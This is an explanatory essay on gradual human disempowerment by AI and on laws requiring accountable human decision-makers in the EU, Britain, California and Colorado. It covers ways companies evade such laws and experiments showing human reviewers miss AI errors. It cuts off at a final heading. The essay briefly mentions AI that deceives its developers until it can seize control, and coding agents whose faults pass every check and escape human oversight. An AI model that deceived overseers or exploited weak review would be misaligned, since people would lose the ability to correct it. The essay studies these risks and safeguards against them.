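# Institutional safeguards against human disempowerment, and whether a slow AI transition would be used to build them

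## How people could lose influence, and what a slower transition might allow

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them. Most earlier research on severe risks from AI dealt with faster disasters, such as an attack with a biological weapon made using AI, or an AI system that deceives its developers until it is strong enough to seize control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the slower scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), arguing that people could lose control of their own societies even if no AI system ever seeks power and each system does what its designers intended. By October 2026 the idea had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, in which one researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem".

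Some people who take this danger seriously are gradualists, who want to slow AI down by spreading the transition to advanced AI over years or decades. They argue, in part, that societies could use the extra time to build safeguards, meaning laws, institutions or tools that preserve people's influence over the decisions that affect them. Judging that argument requires knowing what people stand to lose, because a safeguard has to protect it or replace it.

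### Why institutions have served people so far

A factory owner who cares only about profit still has to pay wages high enough to attract workers, and has some interest in those workers being healthy and able to read. The workers spend their wages, so other firms make things that workers want. A ruler who cares only about power also needs people with incomes to tax, officials who carry out orders and soldiers who obey them, and these people may stop cooperating if the ruler pushes them too far. Broadcasters and film studios need audiences and, until recently, needed people to write and perform.

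Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the economy, culture and the state have served people reasonably well because people influence them both explicitly and implicitly. People exercise explicit influence on purpose, when they vote or choose what to buy. Implicit influence comes from being needed. It is easy to overlook because nobody has to do anything to exercise it and, as they note, nobody has ever seen a society without it.

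AI could remove the need for human labor. If an AI system does a factory's work for less than the workers' wages, an owner who keeps the human staff out of loyalty loses customers to cheaper rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure in government offices, the arts and even companionship, and expect those who resist it to eventually lose out to those who don't. No one has to want the overall result, because each step can be a sensible decision by a manager with a budget.

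Explicit influence then weakens too, although the formal rights may stay in place. A consumer without a wage has little to spend. Governments respect votes partly because ignoring them would bring strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers reluctant to fire on a crowd. If AI systems do the work, produce the revenue and guard the buildings, a government has less to fear from ignoring a vote. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits and so has little incentive to represent its citizens. Some oil-rich governments are already close to this position.

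Two further steps make the argument more worrying. First, where a business or a ministry already gains from something that harms people, AI may pursue the gain more effectively than human staff did. Anthony Aguirre, in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, describes how this could change social media. Feeds that now choose among existing posts would generate content for one person to consume compulsively, and the feeds would learn from every response. Second, losses of influence spread. A company that profits from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and publicity, win friendlier rules and a friendlier public, and then replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues use the same point to answer the objection that people would notice and stop this. The institutions people would use to push back, such as governments and the press, are under the same pressure.

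All of this is reasoning about incentives, and only part of it can be tested against history. Governments have seized property, revoked rights and carried out genocide while they still depended on human labour. Kulveit and colleagues read those episodes as evidence that this dependence keeps people's influence above some minimum. Even then, they argue, people kept some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. No past case shows directly what happens once governments no longer depend on human labour.

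### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The loss could be mild or severe. In the mild form, relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or even grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks. In an economy that had grown twentyfold, for example, households might live better than ever while AI-run companies traded mostly with one another, and household spending might be too small a share of the total to steer what the economy produces. In the severe form, absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure what they need. In the same economy, AI-run companies might outbid households for land and energy, so that many people could not afford food or housing. Kulveit and colleagues count the severe form as an existential catastrophe, because people who cannot get resources may be unable to keep themselves alive.

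The distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment matters for timing. Relative disempowerment may be quite pleasant. Rising incomes hide the loss of influence, and a politician who warned against it would have to persuade people who were getting richer. But if absolute disempowerment followed, people would have to resist it with whatever influence they had left. The distinction also helps in judging safeguards. A monthly payment to every citizen, for example, could hold off absolute disempowerment for as long as the payments continued but do nothing about relative disempowerment.

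### Four kinds of response, and a gloomy verdict

Kulveit and colleagues sort the possible responses into four categories.

To measure the loss of human influence, researchers could track how much of national income goes to labour, how much of the popular culture people consume comes from AI, and how far courts, legislatures and security forces rely on AI. These figures would not prevent the loss by themselves, but they would make it harder to assume that people are still in control just because they are prosperous.

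To limit AI's influence, governments could require that a person review an AI system's output in critical decisions and have the power to change or reject it. They could also restrict what AI systems may own, or tax the revenue AI generates and use the money to support people.

Proposals to strengthen human influence include faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates. An AI delegate is an AI system that represents one person's interests in negotiation, consultation or politics. Proponents hope it could keep pace with other AI systems where that person could not.

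*Aligning the whole system.* This last category is more a research programme than a policy. It studies how a whole society of people and AI systems, each responding to the others, could keep serving what people want, whereas most technical work on alignment tries to make a single AI system do what its designers want. Researchers have not yet agreed on what success would look like for a whole society.

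The researchers say that limits on AI, the second category, will mostly serve as stopgaps. Every limit gives up something valuable, such as a cheaper service or a quicker decision, and the more it gives up, the more a company or country gains by getting around it. A bank that must employ a human loan officer, for example, can do so and still approve whatever the software recommends. The problem with redistribution is that it shifts the burden of keeping people influential onto the state. The researchers conclude that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

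That was in January 2025. Many proposals have appeared since then, some of them detailed. The stopgap verdict is still the harder problem, because even a well-designed safeguard can fail once it becomes burdensome to keep.

### The gradualist claim

Gradualists agree that the problem has no ready solution, and they treat this as a reason to slow down. The most fully worked-out plan is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. In it, the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* is explicitly a recommendation, not a prediction. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, stated its central claim in an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026), saying that a delay gives society more time to prepare and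 to solve the problems that superintelligence brings. His co-author Thomas Larsen spoke of spreading the development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

Gradualism in this sense is a goal, though it is easy to confuse with a forecast. Gradualists think a slow transition will happen only if governments or companies bring it about. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect the effects of AI to take decades anyway, much as those of electricity did. If they are right, nobody has to negotiate for the extra time.

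MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), give a reason why more time could help whatever the safeguard. Technology can speed up a great deal, while human thought, human learning and the calendars of institutions cannot. They ask readers to imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 with all of its inventions, but with everybody awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. They also cite the approval of the first COVID-19 vaccine in the United States, where a key meeting took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A rule like that does little harm when change is slow, but if a century's worth of change came in ten years, a month would hold about ten months' worth of change at the old pace.

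The same writers also argue that agreements to share power, and reforms that make slow institutions quicker, are feasible only before AI takes off, so it would be a mistake to leave them to a future superintelligence. They are calling for early preparation, not delay, but gradualists can use the same argument, because a delay lengthens the period in which such measures are still possible.

Even in the slowed-down scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who published an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan. People would therefore lose most of the implicit influence that comes from their labour within about ten years, even if the slowdown went as planned. The delay would give societies some years to build something to replace the lost influence, so a gradualist who is worried about disempowerment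 has to be optimistic that they will build it, as well as that the delay will happen.

The essay *nice ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes a fairly gentle transition in which AI stays more or less under control at first, the Earth becomes a protected zone, and something like property rights survives. Markets also come to run on methods of coordination too fast and complex for people to take part in. The essay still predicts that ordinary humans and most of their interests will die out within a few decades, and calls this a moderately confident guess. The guess is hard to check, but the scenario points to a weakness in many plans: property rights are worth less if owners cannot follow the markets in which their property trades.

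### Four safeguards

Four safeguards come up repeatedly in proposals for using the time:

- Laws that require an accountable human decision-maker would put a named person, whom others can question and sanction, in charge of important decisions such as a prison sentence or the refusal of a benefit.
- Broad sharing of AI-generated wealth would replace lost wages, for instance through a publicly owned investment fund that pays every citizen a dividend.
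- Protection of citizens' bargaining leverage would preserve the things that people can withhold and the powerful need, among them work, taxes, obedience, votes and custom.
- AI tools for civic oversight would help citizens to follow what their government does, to question it and to take part.

Keep The Future Human combines versions of most of them. Aguirre wants the world to stop short of AI that matches people across the board, at least for a while, and to build controllable tools in the meantime. He would keep people deeply involved in key decisions. Governments would tax AI companies and put part of the receipts into a fund that holds the companies' shares and pays dividends. Each person would have an AI assistant with a fiduciary duty like the one a lawyer owes a client, and residents could "talk to a city" through a system that gathers the views of millions of them. He does not expect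 any of this to arise by default, and he thinks many people would lose their jobs over a period of years even if his limits held.

The list covers the four categories of Kulveit and colleagues unevenly. Laws about human decision-makers and taxes on AI revenue are both limits on AI, which those researchers expect to hold only for a time. Civic tools strengthen explicit influence. Only the protection of leverage directly targets implicit influence, and it also seems hardest to write into law, because a parliament cannot make the powerful need people by passing a statute.

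### Would society really stand by?

The case for safeguards assumes that people would otherwise gradually lose power, which is open to doubt. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment for technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts to it. He observes that in these scenarios every feedback loop makes the danger worse and the public passively watches.

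Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters demanded protective rules on AI. Jedlička adds that the workers whom AI displaces are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. He also expects countries to handle the disruption differently, because Europe has welfare states, China is ruled by the Communist Party and the American market is lightly regulated. He even thinks that fear of advanced AI could set off an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives, and that this could redirect or halt its development.

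This is a serious objection to any scenario in which disempowerment proceeds smoothly from early chatbots to the end of elections, but it weakens the case for safeguards less. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that some paths may still end in disempowerment, though he thinks the scenario is too neatly drawn. He expects hostile camps to form if nobody addresses job losses and exclusion through redistribution, protected roles or other institutional measures. These measures overlap considerably with the safeguards above. Resistance also depends on the influence that people could lose. The screenwriters could bargain because studios needed their scripts. A strike by people whose work nobody needs is much weaker, and every precedent on his list comes from a time when employers and governments still needed workers.

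A reaction might also come too late. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that governments attend to visible crises and neglect structural risks that nobody can see. Gradual disempowerment is a near-perfect example of such a risk, at least while incomes are rising. The critique is therefore best taken as a warning against confidence in any one path. Societies may well push back, perhaps violently, and would probably do so more effectively if they already had institutions to act through.

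### How fast AI is moving

The time available is short compared with how long legislatures usually take to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimated in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI grows more than 500 times faster than the human total. Once AI can stand in for human researchers, they expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. The pace has picked up since they published. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly that summer. He called for slower improvement in capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up.

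The AI Futures Project thinks his proposals do not go nearly far enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued on 1 December that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together. Without such a deal, superintelligence arrives in 2030 in the AI Futures Project's scenario, which leaves about four years from the end of 2026.

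## Laws that require an accountable human decision-maker

Most public law developed around human officials, who can give reasons for a decision and answer for it in court. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out that doctrines on due process, equal protection and the delegation of power presuppose such a person. Legislatures rarely had to require a human decision-maker, because for most purposes only a human could decide. Company law has a similar gap, since firms may use AI at scale without it being clear who is responsible when the AI in effect makes the decisions.

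To put an accountable person in charge, a law has to specify which decisions it covers, since some automated decisions, such as spam filtering, don't need a person's approval. It also has to specify what authority, training and information the decision-maker needs, what the affected person can demand (such as an explanation, human review or an independent appeal), and who is liable if the decision was unlawful. Few existing laws do all of this. Most let AI decide first and give people a right to request human review afterwards.

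### The European Union

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Other articles entitle the person to meaningful information about the logic involved. In practice, Article 22 often works more as a right to appeal automated decisions than as a ban on them.

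The law left a gap where one company produces a score and another acts on it. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the agency would owe people nothing under Article 22, and the bank would usually be unable to explain a score it had bought.

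A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a phone company's refusal to give a customer in Austria a contract costing ten euros a month. The court held that such a customer can demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a formula is not enough.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital law. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), by the network of digital rights groups EDRi, describes this as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states then seem to have dropped the change, since a draft of their first compromise text no longer contained it, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

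The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human involvement at an earlier stage. It applies to "high-risk" uses, including credit scoring, hiring and eligibility for public benefits, and can cover systems that only assist a human decision. Article 14 requires companies that build such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Article 26 requires the companies and agencies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Those companies and agencies must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them, and another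 article gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role. None of these duties will apply before December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that someone be able to intervene, but generally not that someone decide each case, so one overseer could monitor thousands of credit decisions on a screen. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a street camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with some exemptions for police and border authorities.

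### Britain's looser version

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but loosened its limits on solely automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The strict limits now cover only decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnicity. For most other significant decisions, a company may let software decide as long as it informs the people affected, hears their objections, and lets them obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

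The difference from the EU may be small for someone an automated decision has just gone against, because their rights afterwards are nearly the same. But a company in the EU needs one of a few specific reasons to leave humans out of the decision, while a company in Britain mostly needs only a complaints procedure. This matters for gradual disempowerment because people who do not know about the procedure, or are too tired to use it, will live with the automated result.

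### American states

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, sets one of the strictest rules anywhere, but only for health insurance. Insurers may use AI when checking whether a treatment is medically necessary, but the AI may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide, and they must consider the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation. State regulators may inspect the software. Other states, including Arizona and Texas, passed laws with a similar aim in 2025.

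This law comes closest to requiring an accountable human decision-maker, because the clinician has to act before the refusal takes effect and can lose their professional licence. Most other laws make the company liable, which makes sense for compensation but leaves it unclear which person should answer for the decision.

Colorado shows how hard it is to bring a broader rule into force. Its AI Act of May 2024 would have required companies that build or use AI for important decisions to take reasonable care, but it never took effect. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, companies criticised the law heavily, legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, and after a federal lawsuit the state's attorney general promised not to enforce it while a replacement was pending. The governor signed that replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*,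 on 14 May 2026. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the replacement, called the 2024 law "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the new law drops many of the procedural duties, such as impact assessments. The law now mostly requires notice, explanation and review. It covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services if an automated output "materially influences" them. After a bad outcome, the person affected can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, look at the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand the system's intended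 use, its limitations and the main factors behind the result.

On paper, this describes a competent reviewer better than Article 22 does, but the exemptions are wide. Most health-care providers and health insurers are exempt from the main duties except as employers, and insurers that comply with a separate state law on algorithms count as compliant. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many of the organisations most likely to use such systems are exempt, and that individuals cannot sue.

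California has also written general rules on automated decisions under its privacy law. They start on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's, and apply only if the software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a system falls outside the rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

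| Law | When it applies | Where a person comes in | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Usually on request, after the decision | Data protection authorities, and affected people in court |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk systems, including many that only assist | An overseer while the system is in use | National regulators |
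| UK Act of 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | On request, after the decision | The data protection regulator, and affected people in court |
| California SB 1120 | Refusing, delaying or changing care as not medically necessary | A clinician, before the decision | State health-insurance regulators |
| California privacy rules | Software that replaces human decision-making | Through an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions | The state privacy agency and attorney general |
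| Colorado SB 26-189 | Outputs that materially influence a decision | On request, after a bad outcome | The attorney general only |

### One refused loan, in Germany and in Colorado

Suppose a nurse applies for a car loan. A credit agency's software gives her a low score, a loan officer at the bank sees it, and the bank turns her down.

In Germany, if the bank drew strongly on the score, the agency's scoring counts as an automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling, even though a loan officer sent the refusal. The agency can then lawfully produce the score only under one of the exceptions in Article 22. If it relies on a contract or on her consent, she can ask for someone at the agency to look at her case. She can also ask for an explanation, which is normally due within a month, and might learn that the software had counted an old address against her. If the officer only passed on the result,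 she has the same claims against the bank. She can complain to a regulator or sue for damages.

No one at the bank has to properly review a loan applicant's file until she asks. The AI Act would partly change that by requiring the bank to assign a trained person to oversee its scoring system. But systems put on the market before these duties begin are exempt until someone substantially modifies them.

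In Colorado, the lender must have told her that it uses such software, but a prominent public notice is enough. Under rules that the attorney general adopted in November 2026, a score is presumed to have influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw it before or while deciding, according to a recruiter's account, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). The lender can rebut this with evidence that the loan officer independently analysed substantial other information, and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. If it succeeds, the law does not apply to the lender's decision to refuse her.

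If the nurse's application fails, she gets an explanation within 30 days. If she requests a human review, the lender has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish the review, and the reviewer may not use AI. She can have a wrong income figure corrected, but not the score, because the statute excludes predictions and scores from correction.

She might still not get the review, because the lender owes her one only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Draft rules from August, summarised by Byte Back (2026), listed the size of the harm and the company's capacity among the factors. They presumed review to be reasonable where someone suffers a severe and irreversible loss of a basic need such as housing. A car loan probably falls short of that. If the lender ignores her, she cannot sue under this law. The attorney general cannot act for her for now either, because a court has paused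 enforcement while it considers a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

California's rules might not protect a loan applicant at all. They would not cover the automated system if an attentive loan officer was involved in the decision. Many loans are exempt anyway, because California's privacy law excludes financial data that federal law already covers. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's law does apply to various kinds of data that California exempts.

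### Ways around the rule

When a law covers only solely automated decisions, the cheapest way for a company to comply may be to add a person who does very little. In their 2018 guidance on Article 22, European data protection authorities warned companies not to fabricate human involvement, and said the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. Britain's requirement of "meaningful" involvement and California's test for reviewers have the same purpose. But the company is the first to judge whether its reviewer met the standard. If it wrongly decides that the rules don't apply, the person affected may get no notice, and so may not know there is anything to complain about.

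An advisory score can determine the outcome even when a human formally makes the decision. The SCHUFA ruling addresses this in principle but leaves room for argument about what counts as drawing strongly on a score. Colorado's approach is more practical because it presumes that a score mattered if the decision-maker saw it, which is easier to check. Staney quotes an example from the rules in which a manager interviews candidates, reads their work samples and also looks at their AI scores. The law still presumes that the scores mattered, but this manager can probably show otherwise, unlike one who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

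Sign-off can also be nominal, when a person has every power the law requires but never uses it. Colorado's list of evidence is aimed at this, and includes whether the reviewer had enough time and whether the company ever made a decision that went against the software. Staney thinks most employers could not produce such evidence today. In 20 years in recruitment, he cannot remember anyone asking recruiters to show how they had chosen a candidate, only how quickly they had done it.

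The loopholes that matter most in the next few years may be exemptions for tools that prepare information for a decision without formally making it. Colorado exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer. This was sensible for simple office software, but a language model can now reduce a 200-page benefit file to the single page on which an official relies. If that page leaves out a doctor's letter, the official may refuse the claim in good faith, and there is no score to challenge. The AI Act has a comparable exemption for preparatory tasks, except where the system profiles people.

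Colorado's law also excludes advertising, marketing and product recommendations. A lender could use AI to decide who sees its best loans without ever having to refuse the people it left out. Those people would have no adverse outcome to appeal, and no human would be involved at any point.

### Proposals that go further

David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, has suggested two rights that avoid some of these problems. People would have the right to talk to a person when dealing with a large company or organisation, and the right to appeal important decisions about them to a human. He presents these as quick ideas for a new bill of rights, which societies could work out during a pause in AI development.

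The right to appeal would depend on how important the decision is, regardless of how the company made it. This would improve on existing laws because a company would gain nothing by adding a token reviewer, and a claimant would not have to prove that software was involved. The right to talk to a person is easier to evade, since a company could satisfy it with a call-centre worker who can only read out the refusal. Both rights would need detailed rules of the kind Colorado has begun to write, above all that the reviewer must have the authority to change the result and enough time to consider it.

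Weapons need a different approach, because nobody can appeal against a drone strike after it happens. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei worries that an automated army would obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers might refuse. He wants fully autonomous weapons, and especially the systems that coordinate them, to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A legal review panel or the courts could control an "off switch", and developers could train the systems to seek out and respond to legitimate authority, either instead or as well. He would also ban domestic use of these weapons.

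An off switch leaves the judgement with people, but they have to learn of an unlawful operation in time to stop it, and a government planning one would try to hide it from them. A system trained to respond to legitimate authority could react at once, but in a constitutional crisis it would have to decide whose authority was legitimate, which is the kind of decision the rules are supposed to keep with humans. The off switch therefore fits the purpose better, provided the panel has its own source of information about how the weapons are being used.

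### Does a costly mandate invite evasion?

Some simple arithmetic helps to test the argument of Kulveit and colleagues that the costlier a limit on AI is, the more tempting it becomes to evade. A company that thinks only about money will skip a genuine review if the review costs more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it:

*cost of review > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty*

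Suppose a proper review takes half an hour of a loan officer's time and costs $20. Colorado's consumer protection law allows a penalty of up to $20,000 per violation. At that maximum, a lender would lose money by faking reviews if the chance of a penalty for each one exceeded one in a thousand. This is encouraging because it means a mandate can work even if most offenders are never caught.

Suppose AI has become much better than loan officers at predicting who will repay, and competitors answer customers within seconds. With human review, the lender then loses good customers and makes more bad loans, so the true cost of review might be $2,000 a case. The chance of a penalty would have to exceed one in ten to deter the lender from skipping the review. These figures are invented, but they show why the incentive to cheat grows as AI improves, even if the law doesn't change.

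Colorado's enforcement looks thin even for the cheaper case. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time post, or about two days' work a week. The law will be in force for only half of that year, so the figure may rise. Until 2030, companies that fix a violation within 60 days of a notice can generally avoid a penalty, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A company therefore risks fairly little by waiting for a notice before it takes reviews seriously.

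Liability could give companies a financial reason to make reviews genuine. If refused applicants could sue, as they can under the GDPR, the people with the most reason to notice a sham review could also act on it. Putting the burden of proof on the company also helps, since the company holds the records. Colorado does this when the dispute is over whether its law applies, and could do the same when it is over whether a review was genuine. In most cases, its law already stops developers and users of AI from shifting their own liability for unlawful discrimination onto each other by contract. It also states that using an automated system is no defence to any legal duty. Liability should fall mainly on the company because it can hire more reviewers, even though a reviewer with two minutes per case may be the easiest person to blame.

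Audits would raise the chance of detection. Colorado requires companies to keep compliance records for three years, and an auditor could use them to see how long reviewers spent on each file and how often they disagreed with the software. Neither figure proves much alone. A low rate of disagreement may mean the software is good, and a company that feared an audit could tell its staff to overrule the software in a few harmless cases each month. A stronger test would be to slip files with known errors into the reviewers' work and count how many they caught.

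Both remedies do more about companies that break the law than about companies that get it changed, but most of the evidence so far is of companies getting it changed. Colorado's 2024 law required human review on appeal if it was technically feasible. The 2026 law requires it if it is commercially reasonable, so the company's costs can count against the person asking. As AI gets cheaper and human reviewers stay expensive, more reviews could become commercially unreasonable, which would shrink the duty without another vote. Lobbying continued after the 2026 law passed. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, submitted in October, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for a delay of at least twelve months after the final rules and for a narrower presumption about scores. Tougher liability would give businesses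 more reason to ask for such changes.

This does not make the outcome inevitable. The Chamber asked for delay because of cost and uncertainty, which any new regulation brings, and the attorney general adopted rules that included a presumption. The apparent retreat over Article 22 suggests that organised opposition can also protect a rule. California's law on medical denials has survived, perhaps because it requires insurers to use doctors for work that doctors already did, and because both patients and doctors want it.

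Legislators can make a mandate cheaper, and so easier to keep, by requiring human review only for people who lose out and ask for it. If a lender refuses a fifth of its applicants and one in twenty of those asks for a review, humans look at only 1% of all applications. AI, and whoever sets its targets, controls the other 99%. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues criticise rights-based rules on similar grounds, saying they treat harms one person at a time and miss how AI reorganises decisions at scale. A right of appeal can get one applicant a loan while people lose their influence over who gets credit in general. A mandate broad enough to preserve that influence would cost far more and give companies a much stronger reason to escape it.

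## Whether human reviewers really decide

A right to human review helps people only if reviewers notice wrong outputs and change them. Legislators have mostly assumed that reviewers will. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) surveys about 40 policies that call for human oversight and concludes from the available evidence that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. It also warns that requiring oversight can do harm by reassuring the public about a faulty system and making it easier for an agency to adopt one.

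Experiments since then mostly support his doubts, but some reviewers also fail in the opposite way, by overruling good advice.

### Hiring and lending with a biased AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment run for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were 528 volunteers who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a small loan to pay back. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and earned more if the people they picked had done well.

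About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, professionals followed the generic AI, which discriminated, as readily as the fair one. Those who chose alone favoured women, while those who used the generic AI favoured men. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared, but bias by nationality did not shrink.

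The professionals often overrode the AI, though, partly to suit their own preferences. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. An auditor who counted overrides would have seen plenty of independent judgement, even though the AI's bias was shifting the results.

In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. This finding is relevant to any law that lets a company supply its own reviewer.

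Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc had found similar selectiveness in the Netherlands. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), they reported three experiments, which showed no sign that people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. In one, the 904 participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after a scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias, which is mildly encouraging, although institutions can't rely on scandals to keep reviewers alert.

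### Errors that look like correct answers

Automation bias is easier to see in tasks that have a right answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which doctors trained in AI could choose whether to consult a language model's advice. One group's advice was error-free, and the other's contained some errors. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9%. Those with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower, and 18 points lower on their first choice of diagnosis, despite their training and their freedom to ignore the model.

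An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, measured how often specialists resist a wrong suggestion. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. A hospital would probably not keep a product that erred so often, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to a bad suggestion than of how often patients would suffer from one.

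AI agents, which carry out whole tasks instead of giving advice, raise the same problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made an automatic check fail, and sometimes had a fault that passed every check. Participants readily spotted faulty work when a check failed. They often missed the faults that passed every check, and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

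When a loan or benefit is wrongly refused, usually nothing alerts the office, because the letter looks the same as a correct one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking finished work cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so people must supervise agents while they work. This would use up much of the time that agents save, and people may not do it anyway. In interviews before Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, one regular user admitted to scrolling through YouTube while the agent worked.

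These results may not fully apply to real offices. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. At least one trial with real patients was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found that notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help were nearly indistinguishable from notes by doctors who did not, so the doctors were probably not copying its assessments. That comparison did not show what they would do if the chatbot was wrong. The doctors could also talk to the patient, unlike a loan officer reading a file.

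### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

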